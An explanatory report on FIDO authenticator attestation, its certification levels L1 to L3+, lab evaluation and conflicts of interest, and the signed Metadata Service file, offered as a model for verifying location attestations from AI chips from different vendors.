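# FIDO certification levels and metadata as a model for judging attestations from different AI chip vendors

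## Authenticators, attestation and the problem of many vendors

The FIDO (Fast Identity Online) Alliance is an industry association that writes standards for logging in without a password and certifies products that follow them. Under these standards, a user logs in with an *authenticator*, the hardware and software that holds the user's login keys and signs with them. USB security keys are authenticators, and phones can be too. The website, company or agency that accepts the login is the *relying party*. Many manufacturers sell authenticators, and some products withstand attack much better than others. A relying party never handles them and only receives messages over a network. To help relying parties choose, the alliance grades authenticators at several certification levels and publishes signed metadata about each model. Governments and cloud customers who want to rely on signed statements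 from AI chips, for instance about which country a chip is in, have a similar problem, and FIDO has worked on its version for longer.

### How a FIDO login works

The FIDO Alliance released its first specifications in 2014, according to *How many FIDO protocols are needed?* (Angelogianni, Politis and Xenakis, 2021). The current family, FIDO2, works through the browser, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the browser's side as a web standard, *Web Authentication* (2026).

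When a customer registers a security key with a bank, the bank's server generates a random number, the *challenge*, and sends it to the customer's browser with the bank's domain name and a list of acceptable signature algorithms. The browser finds the security key and forwards the request, adding a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the challenge and the web address it is actually connected to. After the customer touches the key or enters a PIN, the device creates a new pair of keys for this bank alone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the bank, which stores it with the customer's account. The industry calls this kind of login credential a *passkey*.

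At the next visit, the bank sends a new challenge. The customer touches the device again, and the device signs the challenge and the address with the private key. The bank checks the signature against the stored public key to confirm that the person logging in controls the credential from the first visit. A thief who copies the bank's database gets only public keys, which cannot sign anything. Resending a recorded signature fails because the next challenge will be different. A fake site at a lookalike address also fails because the browser and authenticator will use the passkey only for the bank's domain.

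### What attestation adds

The W3C standard permits an authenticator to be ordinary software on a general-purpose computer or to run inside a dedicated security chip, and the bank cannot tell which from a correct login signature. A bank that cares about the difference can ask at registration for an *attestation*, a signed statement by the device about what it is, which the bank can check against the maker's certificate.

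Attestation uses a second key pair, which the manufacturer burns into the device in the factory, according to FIDO Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation*. This key pair isn't tied to any particular user or website. When the bank asks for attestation, the device uses the attestation key to sign a message that contains the new passkey's public half and the AAGUID, an identifier for the authenticator's make and model. The bank checks the signature with the attestation certificate, then checks that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts. It usually gets the manufacturer's root certificate from the alliance's metadata service. If both checks succeed, the bank can conclude that the passkey came from a device of the stated model, provided nobody has stolen the attestation key.

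A device can send its AAGUID without a signature, but Zaky, Wiseman and colleagues (2024) stress in *FIDO Attestation* that an unsigned AAGUID is informational only, since software can send another model's number. Some authenticators use the new passkey itself to sign the attestation statement ("self-attestation"), which protects the message from alteration but gives no evidence of who made the device. Attestation is also optional. Many relying parties never ask for it, and in 2024 synced passkeys, which a provider copies between a user's devices, did not supply it.

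If each device had its own attestation key, two websites could compare the certificates they had received and discover that the same device, and so probably the same person, had an account at both. FIDO already gives every site its own passkey to prevent such matching. Manufacturers therefore put the same attestation key in a large batch of devices, so that the certificate identifies the model but not the person. Zaky and colleagues report that the alliance's rules require batches of more than 100,000 devices, while *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, from the security-key maker Yubico, presents the figure as a recommendation.

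Protecting privacy this way weakens security. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one device can write software that passes for any device in the batch. Relying parties then cannot cryptographically distinguish the fakes from the real devices, and if they stop trusting the certificate, they turn away 100,000 or more owners of genuine devices. Laptops often use a different method, in which their security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, identifies itself with its own key only to an intermediary. The intermediary then issues other certificates for use with relying parties. This avoids a shared key but requires everyone to trust the intermediary.

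*Enterprise attestation* is a deliberate exception because it identifies a single unit. An employer may want to know that a login key is one it issued, and not the same model bought by an employee in a shop. The security company HID offers this feature on its smart cards and security keys, and the FIDO Alliance describes how enrollment fails when a device has no certificate tying it to the employer's stock. The alliance's 2026 draft of the security requirements for authenticators bars enterprise attestation from devices certified for consumers. For company devices, the alliance allows two arrangements. The manufacturer can write into the device a permanent list of the relying parties that may ask for the identifying certificate, or the company can control who may ask through the browsers and computers it manages.

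### Why a valid signature is not enough

Suppose the bank receives valid attestations from two devices by different manufacturers. The first device keeps its keys in a chip designed to withstand months of attack in a laboratory, while the second keeps them in memory that any program with administrator rights can read. The bank knows the maker and model of each device, but not how hard either is to break. A weak device also makes its own attestation less trustworthy, because an attestation is only as reliable as the protection around the key that signs it.

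The bank could in principle test the devices itself, but it would need samples, specialists and measuring equipment. A serious examination would also require design documents and source code, which manufacturers do not give to every website that asks. Hundreds of models are on the market. If 1,000 relying parties each examined 300 of them, they would carry out 300,000 examinations when 300 would be enough, and small sites would still have no results. It is much cheaper for someone to examine each model once and publish the result in a form that every relying party can use.

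The FIDO Alliance took on that job. Its participants include both companies that make login technology and companies that rely on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIDO Alliance Expands Authenticator Certifications* names Intel, Microsoft, Google, PayPal, Bank of America and Amazon. The alliance already ran a functional certification, which established that a product followed the specifications and worked with other products. In 2018 it added graded security levels, starting with L1 and L2 and promising higher ones later. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the levels were meant to let a service require a higher level for financial transactions than for general account information. Brett McDowell, then the alliance's executive director, presented the levels and the metadata service as a package, since a level is of little use to a website that cannot look it up during registration.

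Manufacturers belong to FIDO, which grades their products, and pay it a fee for certification, an obvious conflict of interest. The main safeguard is the involvement of outside laboratories at every level above L1. At the top levels, FIDO also relies on certificates from older schemes that it does not control.

### Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and attacks on hardware

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the most important of those schemes, is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. Several governments developed it in the 1990s to replace their separate national criteria. The manufacturer writes down what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Common types of product, such as smart card chips, have ready-made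 sets of requirements called *protection profiles*, which make certificates from different manufacturers comparable. Many certificates also carry an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which measures how thorough the examination was but is often misread as a measure of how secure the product is. A product can earn a high level for a narrow set of claims, so a careful buyer also reads the claims.

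FIPS 140 is a narrower standard, set by the United States government for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and carry out encryption or signing. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules validated under it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the validation program jointly with Canada's cybersecurity agency, and accredited laboratories do the testing. Of the four levels, level 1 requires sound cryptography but little physical protection, level 2 adds seals or other ways to reveal tampering, and levels 3 and 4 require progressively stronger defenses against someone who opens or manipulates the module. The current version is FIPS 140-3, approved in 2019, though the FIDO Alliance draft still refers to its predecessor, FIPS 140-2. Under that draft, if a FIPS 140-2 or Common Criteria validation has already verified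 a requirement, it can replace the FIDO laboratory's own review of source code or circuit design for that requirement.

Much of the work in the more demanding evaluations concerns attacks on the physical device rather than on the mathematics of the cryptography. A *side-channel attack* extracts a secret from measurements of the device while it works, such as its running time, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. For example, a lock might compare a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stop at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first digit then takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can time this precisely can find the digits one after another, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Attacks on signing keys are statistically harder but exploit the same kind of leak, and some need only software running on the same processor.

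In a *fault attack*, the attacker disturbs the device at a chosen moment, for example with a dip in the supply voltage or a laser pulse, to cause a useful error. The processor may skip the instruction that checks the PIN, or it may produce a wrong signature. With one common way of computing RSA signatures, a single wrong signature can be enough to calculate the private key. A device open to either attack can follow the FIDO protocol perfectly and pass every functional test.

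### The same question for AI chips

Several companies design AI chips, and outsiders increasingly want to check facts about chips in someone else's building. A cloud customer may want proof that its data are running in a protected mode. A regulator may want to know where a chip is, and a treaty body may want to know what kind of workload it has been running. Any of these parties is a *verifier*, in roughly the position of the bank. Unlike the bank, however, a verifier checking location needs to identify one particular chip. An attestation that revealed only the model would be useless, so the closer FIDO parallel is enterprise attestation. The chip's owner may also have the most to gain from a false answer.

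Smuggling has made this a practical matter in Washington. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to impose location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It was not yet law on December 4, 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the last senator whose consent they needed had agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

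Even if the act passes, it may not lead to signed statements from chips. The version a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and accepts periodic on-site audits as one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and location signals from the chip as the other options. "Attestation" there appears to mean a company's own assurance, which is much weaker than a signature from a key inside the hardware.

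Nvidia, meanwhile, is acting without a statute. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of its products. The tool and its rules are Nvidia's own. A regulator might receive validly signed location reports from an Nvidia chip and a competitor's chip. One signing key might sit in a hardened part of the processor, and the other in firmware that a determined owner could quickly rewrite. The regulator could not tell from the signatures which key was better protected.

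## What each certification level requires and who checks it

The FIDO Alliance certifies authenticators at five levels: L1, L1+, L2, L3 and L3+. A sixth level, L2+, sits between L2 and L3, but no device can earn it yet. Every certified authenticator must meet at least L1, and the manufacturer (the *vendor* in FIDO's documents) chooses whether to seek a higher level. The table takes the attackers and hardware from the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2025) and the evaluation rules from its certification policy (2025).

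| Level | Attacker assumed | What the authenticator needs | Who evaluates it | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | An ordinary app without special privileges, on an otherwise sound device | Any hardware or software | FIDO's own staff | Reading the vendor's answers |
| L1+ | Malware that temporarily gains high privileges in the operating system | Software hardened against analysis and tampering | Accredited laboratory | Attacking the software |
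| L2 | Malware with permanent control of the operating system, including its core (the kernel) | A restricted operating environment from FIDO's list, and support for attestation | Accredited laboratory | Reading design documents |
| L2+ | Malware that also controls the hypervisor, the layer beneath the operating system | A restricted operating environment with fully isolated resources | Not yet available | Not yet available |
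| L3 | Someone who holds the device and probes or disturbs it without opening the chip | A restricted operating environment that resists such attacks, with an outside certificate | Accredited laboratory | Attacking the device, and reusing the outside certificate |
| L3+ | Someone who opens the chip and works on the silicon | Protection against invasive attacks, with an outside certificate | Accredited laboratory | Attacking the device, and reusing the outside certificate |

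### From ordinary software to opened chips

At L1 the alliance assumes that the operating system is genuine and uncompromised, so this level doesn't cover malware that takes over the phone. The authenticator only has to keep its secrets from ordinary apps and prevent simple copying of its data. The vendor demonstrates some requirements at an event where companies test their products together, and answers a questionnaire about the rest. The Security Secretariat, the FIDO staff responsible for security evaluations, reads the answers, and no laboratory is involved.

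L1+ is for software-only authenticators that must withstand an attacker who has temporarily compromised the phone's operating system. Vendors obfuscate the code to make it hard to read and add checks that detect tampering or debugging. They also use *white-box cryptography*, which blends a key into the program so that the key is hard to extract even for someone who can watch every step of the computation. The alliance does not require any of these techniques, but considers a product unlikely to pass without them.

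An accredited laboratory then attacks the product for 40 person-days within 10 weeks. The testers get the compiled program for iOS or Android and try to reconstruct its code, disable its defenses, feed it false data and extract its keys. Side-channel and fault attacks are easier here than on a chip because the testers can record or alter the computation in software, without an oscilloscope or a laser. Fixing the amount of testing makes results from different products easier to compare, but 40 person-days is much less effort than a criminal group could justify if it could reuse one successful attack against every copy of a popular banking app.

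Some vendors sell the authenticator as a component for other companies' apps. They can submit a demonstration app, with a guide to integrating the component securely. The finished app's protection then depends partly on whether its developers follow the guide.

L2 requires a restricted operating environment, a part of the device kept separate from its main operating system. A USB security key qualifies, as does a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected mode of a phone's or laptop's main processor that runs its own small operating system alongside the main one. The two systems may share a processor, memory and cache, but the protected system must protect its secrets even when an attacker permanently controls the main one. The alliance publishes a list of the environments it accepts.

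L2 requires the entire authenticator to run in the restricted environment, so storing only the key in protected hardware is not enough. The alliance therefore lists a mobile phone with a hardware key store as an example of L1. An L2 authenticator must also support attestation, which is optional at L1.

L2 protects a key without fully controlling how it is used. Up to this level, the authenticator need not restrict its private key to signing valid FIDO messages, according to a note in the FIDO Alliance's 2026 draft of the requirements. Software outside the protected environment may assemble the message and pass it in for signing. In some designs, malware on such a phone might therefore get the key to sign a message with false contents, even if it couldn't steal the key. The rule against this applies to "L2+ and higher", which in practice means L3 and up.

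L2+ is still only outlined. Its restricted environment would have resources that the main system does not share, through either a mechanism in the processor or a separate processor. The alliance says the level covers "substantial" attacks, but its members have not agreed on what those are. The public overview in the FIDO Alliance's *Security Certification* has no row for L2+.

At L3, the attacker has physical possession of the device. The certification policy gives the example of a skilled amateur who connects standard electronic lab equipment to the pins of a chip on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. This attack should not succeed within hours to days, but the example doesn't imply that the device would withstand a month of the same work.

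The example attacker for L3+ is a trained professional who has opened the package and can act directly on the silicon. FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3+* puts the time for such an attack at weeks to months with professional equipment. A device that uses fingerprints or another biometric must pass a separate biometric certification before it can begin evaluation at L3 or above.

### What the evaluators ask to see

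The alliance breaks each level down into numbered requirements. For many of them it also specifies one of five *test assurance modes*, which determine how much evidence the vendor has to produce:

- **A0:** The vendor asserts that the product complies and demonstrates it during functional testing, with no additional documents.
- **A1:** FIDO's staff confirm that the vendor has given a sufficient explanation, for example a written description or an architecture diagram.
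- **A2:** An accredited laboratory confirms that design documents describe how the product meets the requirement.
- **A3:** The laboratory also inspects the relevant source code or circuit design.
- **A4:** The laboratory also operates the device to see whether it behaves as required.

The mode is set for each requirement at each level, so one evaluation can use several modes. For example, the vendor has to state whether the authenticator can serve as the only login factor or only as a second one. At L1 a demonstration is enough (A0), but at L1+ and L2 the laboratory requires documents (A2). Even A4 establishes only that the device does what it should in operation. Penetration testing, in which the laboratory tries to break the device, is separate.

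Under Requirement 1.1, the vendor must define an explicit boundary around the authenticator. The boundary must include everything that creates keys, produces signatures or verifies the user, along with anything else the product relies on to meet FIDO's requirements. If software is inside the boundary, the processor that runs it must be too. A vendor that drew the boundary too narrowly could keep a weak component out of the evaluation. Cloud services and computer networks cannot be included, so an authenticator certificate does not cover a provider's servers.

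At L1 the vendor explains the authenticator's boundary to the secretariat and lists the operating system functions that the authenticator uses. The vendor also declares which of four designs the product follows. The weakest is an app with no effective protection of its secrets against most other apps on the device, and the strongest is an authenticator that runs entirely in a restricted environment. The FIDO Alliance treats even the weakest design as eligible for L1. This seems to conflict with its certification policy, under which an authenticator fails L1 if it makes its secrets readily available to other apps. The secretariat has to decide from the vendor's explanation whether a product with the weakest design fails for that reason (A1).

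At L1+ and L2, the vendor must document the boundary, and a laboratory checks it (A2). At L3, a vendor who relies on a certified TEE also describes its architecture and interfaces, and can add source code. At L3 or L3+, a vendor who relies on a Common Criteria certificate must define the boundary in the *security target*, the manufacturer's document of security claims. The laboratory compares the boundary with the part of the product that the outside certificate covers. Any component inside the boundary that the certificate doesn't cover needs its own FIDO evaluation.

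### Borrowing certificates from other schemes

Testing a chip with a thorough attack is slow and expensive. Many of the chips in security keys are closely related to those in bank cards and passports, and their makers have already paid for this testing. FIDO reuses the results through *companion programs*, which are outside certification schemes that it accepts as part of the evidence at L3 and L3+. The policy requires a companion program at these levels because certifying without one would take a lot of effort and FIDO has no established process for it.

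Three Common Criteria protection profiles count at both L3 and L3+. They cover security chips, cards and chips that run small Java applications, and secure subsystems built into a larger chip. A fourth profile, for TEEs, counts only at L3. It comes from GlobalPlatform, an industry association that writes standards for secure chips and protected environments.

These schemes were not designed around FIDO, so the alliance publishes a *mapping table* that matches each of its requirements to the parts of each profile that cover it. Some requirements have no match. For example, a second-factor authenticator must not store user names in the key handle, the piece of data that refers to a particular login key. A general-purpose security chip has no built-in support for FIDO logins, and the table marks this requirement "NOT COVERED" for all four profiles. The authenticator's own software must then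 meet the requirement, the vendor must include it in the security target, and the laboratory must check it. An L3 certificate therefore combines an older evaluation of the underlying hardware with a newer one of the FIDO software.

Common Criteria also gives L3 and L3+ a more exact meaning than the examples of the amateur and the professional. It grades vulnerability analysis from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and each grade sets the *attack potential* that a product must withstand. Attack potential is a score for how hard an attack is, based on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it takes. L3 requires AVA_VAN.3 or an equivalent, which corresponds to "enhanced-basic" attack potential. L3+ requires at least AVA_VAN.4, which corresponds to "moderate".

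FIDO's highest level therefore requires one grade less than the Common Criteria maximum. Some products exceed that requirement. For instance, the FIDO Alliance notes in version 1.5.1 of its requirements that the profile for secure subsystems calls for AVA_VAN.5. A relying party that knows only that a device is L3+ cannot tell whether the chip inside has AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. At L3, laboratories use different tables to score attacks on TEEs and attacks on smart card chips, so an L3 device with a TEE and one with a smart card chip have passed comparable but different examinations.

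In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance made an exception to its usual reliance on certified protection profiles by accepting an uncertified one at L3 and L3+. Normally an authority first evaluates a profile to check that its requirements are complete and consistent. The accepted profile, GlobalPlatform's *FIDO2 SE Protection Profile* (2024), was released as a public review draft and has the advantage of directly addressing FIDO2 authenticators on secure chips. The vendor must write a security target based on the profile and use the matching table. The exception applies only to products that use version 2.1 of the protocol between authenticators and the computers or phones they connect to.

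### Whether a higher level means a stricter examination

Although L2 ranks above L1+, an L2 evaluation is only a review of documents, whereas the laboratory spends up to 40 person-days attacking an L1+ product. L2 builds on L1 and does not include the L1+ attack test, so L1+ is better understood as a separate branch for software than as a step on the way to L2.

The design does get stronger from L1+ to L2. If malware permanently controls a phone's kernel, the key of an L2 authenticator in a TEE should stay safe, because the hardware separates the TEE from the infected system. An L1+ authenticator runs inside that system, and FIDO expects it to withstand only a temporary break-in. But the TEE software could still have a bug, such as failing to check the length of incoming requests, that lets a malformed request reveal its memory. Because this error is in the code rather than the design, a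 laboratory that reads only the design documents will miss it. Testers who attack the running program, as they do at L1+, would have a better chance of finding it.

This arrangement probably exists because hardware separation offers some protection that an evaluator can assess on paper, especially when the environment is already on FIDO's approved list. Obfuscated software has no such barrier, and the only convincing way to find out how long it resists attack is to attack it. This is a sensible way to spend evaluation money, but it means that L2 gives good evidence about how a device is supposed to work and much weaker evidence about whether the vendor built it correctly.

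A device certified at a low level may still be strong. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of an authenticator built on a smart card chip with hardware countermeasures against attack. It would reach L2 "by default", and L3 or L3+ if the chip already has a suitable outside certificate. The same chip can therefore appear at different levels depending on which evaluations someone has paid for. A security key with an L1 certificate may be poorly protected, or its vendor may have seen no reason to buy a more expensive evaluation. Relying parties cannot tell which from the level. A vendor may also hold certificates for one product at several levels.

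The comparison is more reliable between L2 and L3. An L3 device has to withstand physical attacks as well as malware, and laboratories attack the device as well as reviewing its documentation, so the assumed attacker is stronger and the examination is more demanding. The same is true from L3 to L3+. By contrast, a bank that replaces L1+ with L2 gains a stronger design but loses the penetration test.

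### Which version of the requirements applies

Certificates at the same level can also be issued under different versions of the requirements. FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Security Levels* lists version 1.6 as active, but vendors who want L3 or L3+ must use version 1.5.1. Version 1.5 closed to new certifications on July 10, 2026. The alliance released version 1.7 for review on May 6, 2026, with a warning not to base products on the draft.

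FIDO normally gives vendors six months to move to a new version after a minor change to the test procedures and a year after a major one. In an emergency, such as a widespread flaw, the old version can expire at once. Existing certificates remain valid when a version expires, because the deadline applies only to new certifications and recertifications.

Version 1.5.1 has no expiry date, so the two highest levels can stay on an older text while the lower ones move on. The documents are already inconsistent. In version 1.5.1, the FIDO Alliance describes the profile for secure subsystems as still under development, but in its current public overview it accepts certificates under that profile for L3 and L3+. A relying party can still tell which version a vendor used from the certificate number, which encodes the versions of the requirements and test procedures, the level, the companion program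 and the date.

### Who writes the rules and who pays

Two working groups of FIDO member companies set the rules. The Security and Privacy Requirements Working Group needs a supermajority to change what authenticators must do, which cryptography they may use or which restricted environments qualify, but only a simple majority to change the laboratories' test procedures. The Certification Working Group decides the certification policy and the conditions for accrediting laboratories, also by simple majority.

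Vendors play a large part in writing the requirements. The current draft, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), has two editors, from Thales and OneSpan, which both sell authenticators. The contributors include employees of the chipmakers Intel and Infineon, the mobile operator NTT Docomo and the testing company InfoGard Laboratories. These companies know how authenticators work and fail, and good requirements would be difficult to write without them. They also have products to certify and an interest in requirements those products can meet at a reasonable cost.

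A vendor that wants L1+ or higher chooses an accredited laboratory, agrees on a price and pays the laboratory directly. The vendor also pays the alliance a certification fee for each implementation. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Security Laboratory Accreditation* lists the fees that laboratories pay, which are an initial fee, a yearly fee and a fee for a renewal assessment every three years.

Paying the laboratory creates a second conflict of interest, in addition to the one created by FIDO's own fee, because a laboratory that fails many products may lose customers to one that fails few. Credit rating agencies have the same problem, since bond issuers pay them to rate their bonds. Some of the roles also overlap, as one of the accredited laboratories, atsec, is a FIDO member.

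FIDO vets laboratories mainly through accreditation. FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* requires a laboratory to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and to hold at least one other accreditation from an accepted outside scheme, such as Common Criteria, FIPS 140 or EMVCo, the payment card industry's standards body. Its evaluators must also complete FIDO's training and pass a test. For Common Criteria laboratories, ISO/IEC (2021) adds rules on impartiality, including one that bars evaluators from evaluating a product they helped develop. Applus+ Laboratories, another company that evaluates authenticators for FIDO, says its engineers never take part in developing products.

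The alliance's rules for a sister program, which certifies services that check identity documents, include more specific safeguards. The FIDO Alliance (2021) bars vendors from owning a laboratory in that program without its approval. A laboratory applying to the program must also disclose what share of its revenue comes from each of its ten largest vendor customers, which would reveal whether it depends heavily on one of them. However, the same rules require laboratories to accept one another's results without further investigation. That avoids duplicate work but removes one way a strict laboratory might expose a lax one.

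The second safeguard is review by FIDO's secretariat. The laboratory sends its evaluation report to the vendor and the secretariat, which must approve the report before the vendor can request a certificate. Secretariat staff have no vote in the Certification Working Group, which gives them some distance from the companies that set the policy. A vendor who disagrees with their decision can file a dispute, and a team of staff and member representatives then decides whether the dispute is valid and who should handle it.

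Outside accreditation is probably the stronger of the two protections. A laboratory that passed bad products could have its license revoked by bodies that FIDO does not control, and much of its other business depends on that license. The secretariat sees a report and not the device, so it can catch missing evidence or poor reasoning but is unlikely to notice a carelessly run test. The conflict of interest therefore matters most at L1, where FIDO's staff are the only evaluators and work from the vendor's own account. At L2 an independent laboratory reads the documents, which the vendor still writes. L3 and L3+ usually add a certificate from an authority outside FIDO.

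Relying parties have no good way to judge for themselves how well these safeguards work. The secretariat keeps evaluation reports in an encrypted database and does not share them, so outsiders cannot compare how strict the laboratories are or see which attacks they tried on a given device. The FIDO Alliance also accepts no legal or financial responsibility to relying parties for losses from a successful attack on an authenticator certified at any level.

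## How the metadata service publishes certification results

The FIDO Alliance's Metadata Service puts the records of all listed models into one signed file, the *metadata BLOB*, which anyone can download without an account. A bank's server keeps a copy and looks up each new authenticator in it while the customer waits. A regulator comparing AI chips from several vendors would need an equivalent file and have to settle similar questions, such as who signs it and how to record a newly found flaw.

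FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2025), version 3.1 of the specification, defines the format of the file and the checks a server must make. Version 3.1.1, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2026), changed a few details in January 2026 but kept the structure.

### What the file records about each model

Each model has its own *entry* in the file. Most of the entry is the *metadata statement*, which describes the model. Under FIDO Alliance's *Metadata Usage Terms (for Relying Parties or Service Providers)*, the vendor contributes this statement and still owns it. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025) defines 35 fields, many of which cover practical matters such as the model's icon. For a security decision, a relying party mainly needs the trust anchors, the key protection type, the user verification methods and the firmware version.

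The *trust anchors* are the certificates the server checks an attestation against. Each can be the manufacturer's root certificate, an intermediate certificate or the attestation certificate itself, and a model can have several for different production batches. One root often covers many models from the same manufacturer, so the attestation certificate must then also identify the model, usually by containing its AAGUID. Otherwise the manufacturer's cheapest device could pass for its most secure one.

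The *key protection type* describes where the authenticator keeps its keys, for example in a dedicated security chip ("secure_element") or a trusted execution environment ("tee"). The FIDO Alliance treats this as a claim about effective security, so if a vendor declares "tee", nobody should be able to extract the user's key or the attestation key without breaking the TEE.

The *user verification methods* are the ways a user can prove to the device that they own it. A phone might accept a fingerprint, a PIN, or a face and a voice together. Vendors can add accuracy figures. In one of the alliance's examples, a fingerprint reader wrongly accepts 0.002% of strangers per enrolled finger, or about 0.01% for a user who enrolls five. These rates are the vendor's own figures unless the device has passed FIDO's separate biometric certification.

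The *firmware version* in the statement is the earliest one still considered trustworthy. If a device has older firmware, the alliance recommends that the server treat the device as higher risk.

When a vendor leaves out certain metadata fields, the server assumes the more secure value. If `isKeyRestricted` is missing, the server assumes that the authenticator signs only valid FIDO messages, although devices up to L2 don't have to guarantee this. If the field about copying keys to other devices is missing, the server assumes that keys never leave the authenticator. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2025) makes `isKeyRestricted` mandatory for certification but doesn't list the key-copying field as mandatory. Evaluators check the mandatory fields as part of certification.

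Besides the metadata statement, the entry contains the model's AAGUID, a list of *status reports* and the date that list last changed. Devices that use U2F, an older FIDO protocol, have no AAGUID, so their entries identify the model by its attestation certificates. An entry can also link to a list of individual devices that relying parties should not trust. This list works with only one attestation method, and FIDO can add a device only if it knows that device's secret key, so in practice the file covers models rather than individual devices.

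### Status reports

The status reports contain most of what changes about a model after its release. The May 2025 version has 19 status values in three groups.

| Group | Status value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | `NOT_FIDO_CERTIFIED` | The model has no FIDO certificate |
| Certification | `SELF_ASSERTION_SUBMITTED` | The vendor has filed a self-certification checklist |
| Certification | `FIDO_CERTIFIED` | The model passed functional certification, an older status that L1 replaces |
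| Certification | `FIDO_CERTIFIED_L1` to `FIDO_CERTIFIED_L3plus` | The model passed certification at that level |
| Certification | `FIPS140_CERTIFIED_L1` to `FIPS140_CERTIFIED_L4` | The model passed FIPS 140 certification at that overall level |
| Certification | `REVOKED` | FIDO has decided that nobody should trust the model, for example because it has a deliberate backdoor |
| Security notification | `USER_VERIFICATION_BYPASS` | Malware can get around the PIN or biometric check |
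| Security notification | `ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE` | An attacker has obtained an attestation key |
| Security notification | `USER_KEY_REMOTE_COMPROMISE` | Attackers can guess, forge or extract users' keys or signatures, for example because the device generates predictable keys |
| Security notification | `USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE` | Someone holding the device can extract users' keys |
| Information | `UPDATE_AVAILABLE` | New firmware is available |

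A status report can include a firmware version. For a certification, this is the lowest version the certificate covers. For a flaw, it is the lowest affected version, and for an update, it is the new version. A certification report can also include the certificate number, the version of the security requirements and the intended market (consumer or enterprise). For example, Yubico's *FIDO Metadata Service (MDS)* reproduces an entry for the YubiKey 5Ci whose only status report records L1 certification on May 12, 2020 under version 1.3 of the requirements.

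Some problems, such as the theft of one attestation key, affect only part of a model's production. A status report can then include the *batch certificate*, the attestation certificate that the affected devices share. In *MDS Validations during Authentication*, Jayawickrama (2022) asked on FIDO's developer forum whether a server should apply metadata changes to devices it had already registered. John Bradley replied that one AAGUID may stand for many millions of keys. He advised servers to store the attestation certificate along with the AAGUID, because they see the attestation only at registration. If a vendor has sold five million security keys of one model and a warning concerns one batch of 100,000, a server that kept only the AAGUID can't tell the affected 2% from the rest.

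The latest report must reflect the model's current status, but it may not contain the model's level. If the latest report announces new firmware, the level is in an earlier one, and the server has to read the whole list to find it. A certification extends to later firmware "until there is a new statusReport", but the FIDO Alliance doesn't specify whether an update notice counts as one. A cautious relying party might treat the new firmware as uncertified until a new certification report appears, while a lenient one would apply the old level to it.

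The specification also describes each FIDO level as stricter than the one before, including L2 as stricter than L1+. Software that compares only levels will therefore rank every L2 device above every L1+ device, even though L2 does not include a penetration test.

### FIPS 140 grades in the same file

A United States agency that must use FIPS-validated cryptography can't infer that validation from a FIDO level. The four FIPS 140 values let its login server require, say, FIPS 140 level 2 in the same lookup that finds the FIDO level. Without them, agency staff would have to look up each model in the government's list and maintain a table linking validations to AAGUIDs. The FIDO Alliance presented these values as a way for regulated organizations to check an authenticator against their exact security criteria before granting access.

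A FIPS report includes the revision of the standard, the certificate number and the expiry date if there is one. It lists the physical security level separately because it can differ from the overall level. A module might be level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security, and an agency worried about stolen devices would care about the second figure. The specification does not list a firmware version field for FIPS reports. Validations cover particular versions of a module, so an agency that needs an exact match still has to follow the link to the certificate.

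FIDO's metadata file records FIPS levels alongside FIDO's own without converting them. A FIPS level 3 module and a FIDO L3 authenticator have passed different tests. Listing both results avoids an argument over equivalence that might never be settled, but leaves the relying party to decide how much weight to give each level. This sets a precedent for chip verifiers to list existing certificates without first agreeing on a common scale.

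The file has no status values for Common Criteria, although L3 and L3+ depend heavily on it. A vendor can mention a Common Criteria certificate in a free-text description, and the specification gives "SecurityKey based on a CC EAL 5 certified chip hardware" as an example. Such text is easy for a person to read but isn't a reliable basis for automated rules on a server.

### How a server checks the file

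The metadata BLOB consists of a header, a payload containing all the entries, and one signature covering both. A relying party's server processes it in the following order.

1. The server obtains and stores the root certificate for the Metadata Service.
2. It downloads the file from a fixed address. It can send the serial number of its current copy, and FIDO's service then replies "not modified" if there is nothing newer.
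3. It finds the signer's certificate chain, either in the header or at a web address given there. Such an address must belong to the same site as the file, so that a forged file can't send the server to certificates on an attacker's site.
4. It checks that the chain leads to the stored root and that no issuer has revoked a certificate in it.
5. It verifies the signature.
6. It checks that the file's serial number is higher than that of its current copy.
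7. It saves the new file.
8. It goes through the entries, skips models that the relying party would never accept, and updates its record of any model whose status has changed.

If the chain, the signature or the serial number is wrong, the server should ignore the file. The revocation check in step 4 applies only to the certificates behind the file's own signature. Makers of server software decide for themselves whether to check the manufacturers' attestation certificates for revocation.

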